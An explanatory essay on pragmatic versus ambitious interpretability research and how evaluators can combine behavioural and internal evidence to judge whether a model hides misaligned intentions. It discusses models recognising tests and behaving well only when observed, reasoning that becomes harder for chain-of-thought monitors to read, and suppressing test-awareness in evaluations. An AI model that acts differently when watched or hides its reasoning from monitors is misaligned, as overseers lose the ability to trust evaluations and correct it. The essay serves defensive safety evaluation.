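Interpretability researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Google DeepMind's team calls its approach pragmatic. It chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that resembles it, and compares internal methods with simpler ones. The team thinks interpretability is good at producing unexpected qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise, so it looks for uses that don't need high confidence. One example is suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested, which could salvage tests that took a lot of work to build.

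Researchers with more ambitious aims want a full specification of a network's computation, partly because a complete enough account might support claims that something is absent from the model. For example, if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything dangerous that might be in the rest. In one online discussion of this idea, a critic replied that no existing explanation accounts for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it covers. Another participant doubted that 99.9% would be enough, because many rules of thumb that each make sense could still have unexpected effects when combined.

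Ambitious work might also clarify what words such as "goal" and "deception" mean for a neural network. Pragmatic work tends to borrow these words from ordinary language, and a probe for deception is limited by the examples its designers chose to label deceptive.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards the pragmatic side. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main focus used to be fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

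One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey adds that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so good conduct in one context may not carry over to another.

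For a decision due in the next few months, the pragmatic researchers have the better case, because nobody can offer a complete account of a leading model by then. But a method's usefulness on today's tasks won't establish that a model has no hidden intentions. To claim that, a developer needs something much closer to the complete account that the ambitious researchers are looking for.

### When the two kinds of evidence agree, conflict or are missing

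Before looking at any results, the developer should write down the safety claim, the situations it covers, and what each method would show if the claim were false. The developer should also test the interpretability tool on models known to have the fault it is meant to detect, and on similar models without it. Otherwise nobody can tell how strongly a negative result supports the claim.

If neither the model's behaviour nor its internals show a problem, evaluators should check whether the same thing could have misled both kinds of evidence. A model that recognises a test may behave well, and any intention to misbehave may stay inactive, so its outputs and activations would both look reassuring. Evaluators should repeat the tests with that recognition suppressed, using random directions as a control, and also take readings from real use. If the results hold, they should report the tested range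 and the tool's detection rate along with the claim that the model is safe.

**If both kinds of evidence show a problem**, the bad behaviour alone is reason enough to delay release. Evaluators can use the internal finding to search for other situations that activate the same features, then retest the model in those situations after fixing it. A fix that removes the behaviour only in the original test may have taught the model to recognise that test.

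If a model behaves badly but an interpretability tool finds nothing wrong inside it, the behaviour is the evidence to trust. The tool has missed something, or the behaviour has a different cause from the one the tool was built to detect. Although the action still happened, the tool's result might eventually help to show that the model was confused and not malicious, which would change the remedy.

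**If the model behaves well but its internals look worrying**, the developer should treat the internal finding as a hypothesis and try to produce behaviour that would confirm or refute it. This involves suppressing the representation, comparing the effect with random controls, and writing more realistic tests without the details that let the model recognise the old ones. For Sonnet 4.5, this would mean reporting the suppression results next to the perfect honeypot score. If serious attempts don't confirm the finding, the developer can give it less weight but should keep monitoring the feature while the model is in use.

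If one kind of evidence is missing, a safety claim should say so rather than treating the gap as evidence that the model is safe. A company that can reach a model only through its text has no internal evidence, and a developer that can't safely stage a real opportunity for sabotage has no behavioural evidence of how the model would respond to one. The claim then has to rest on the other kind of evidence and on limits to what the model can do, such as restricted permissions and human approval for irreversible actions. If both kinds are missing, the claim can rest only on those limits and the model's lack of capability, and the developer has to reconsider it whenever a more capable model arrives.
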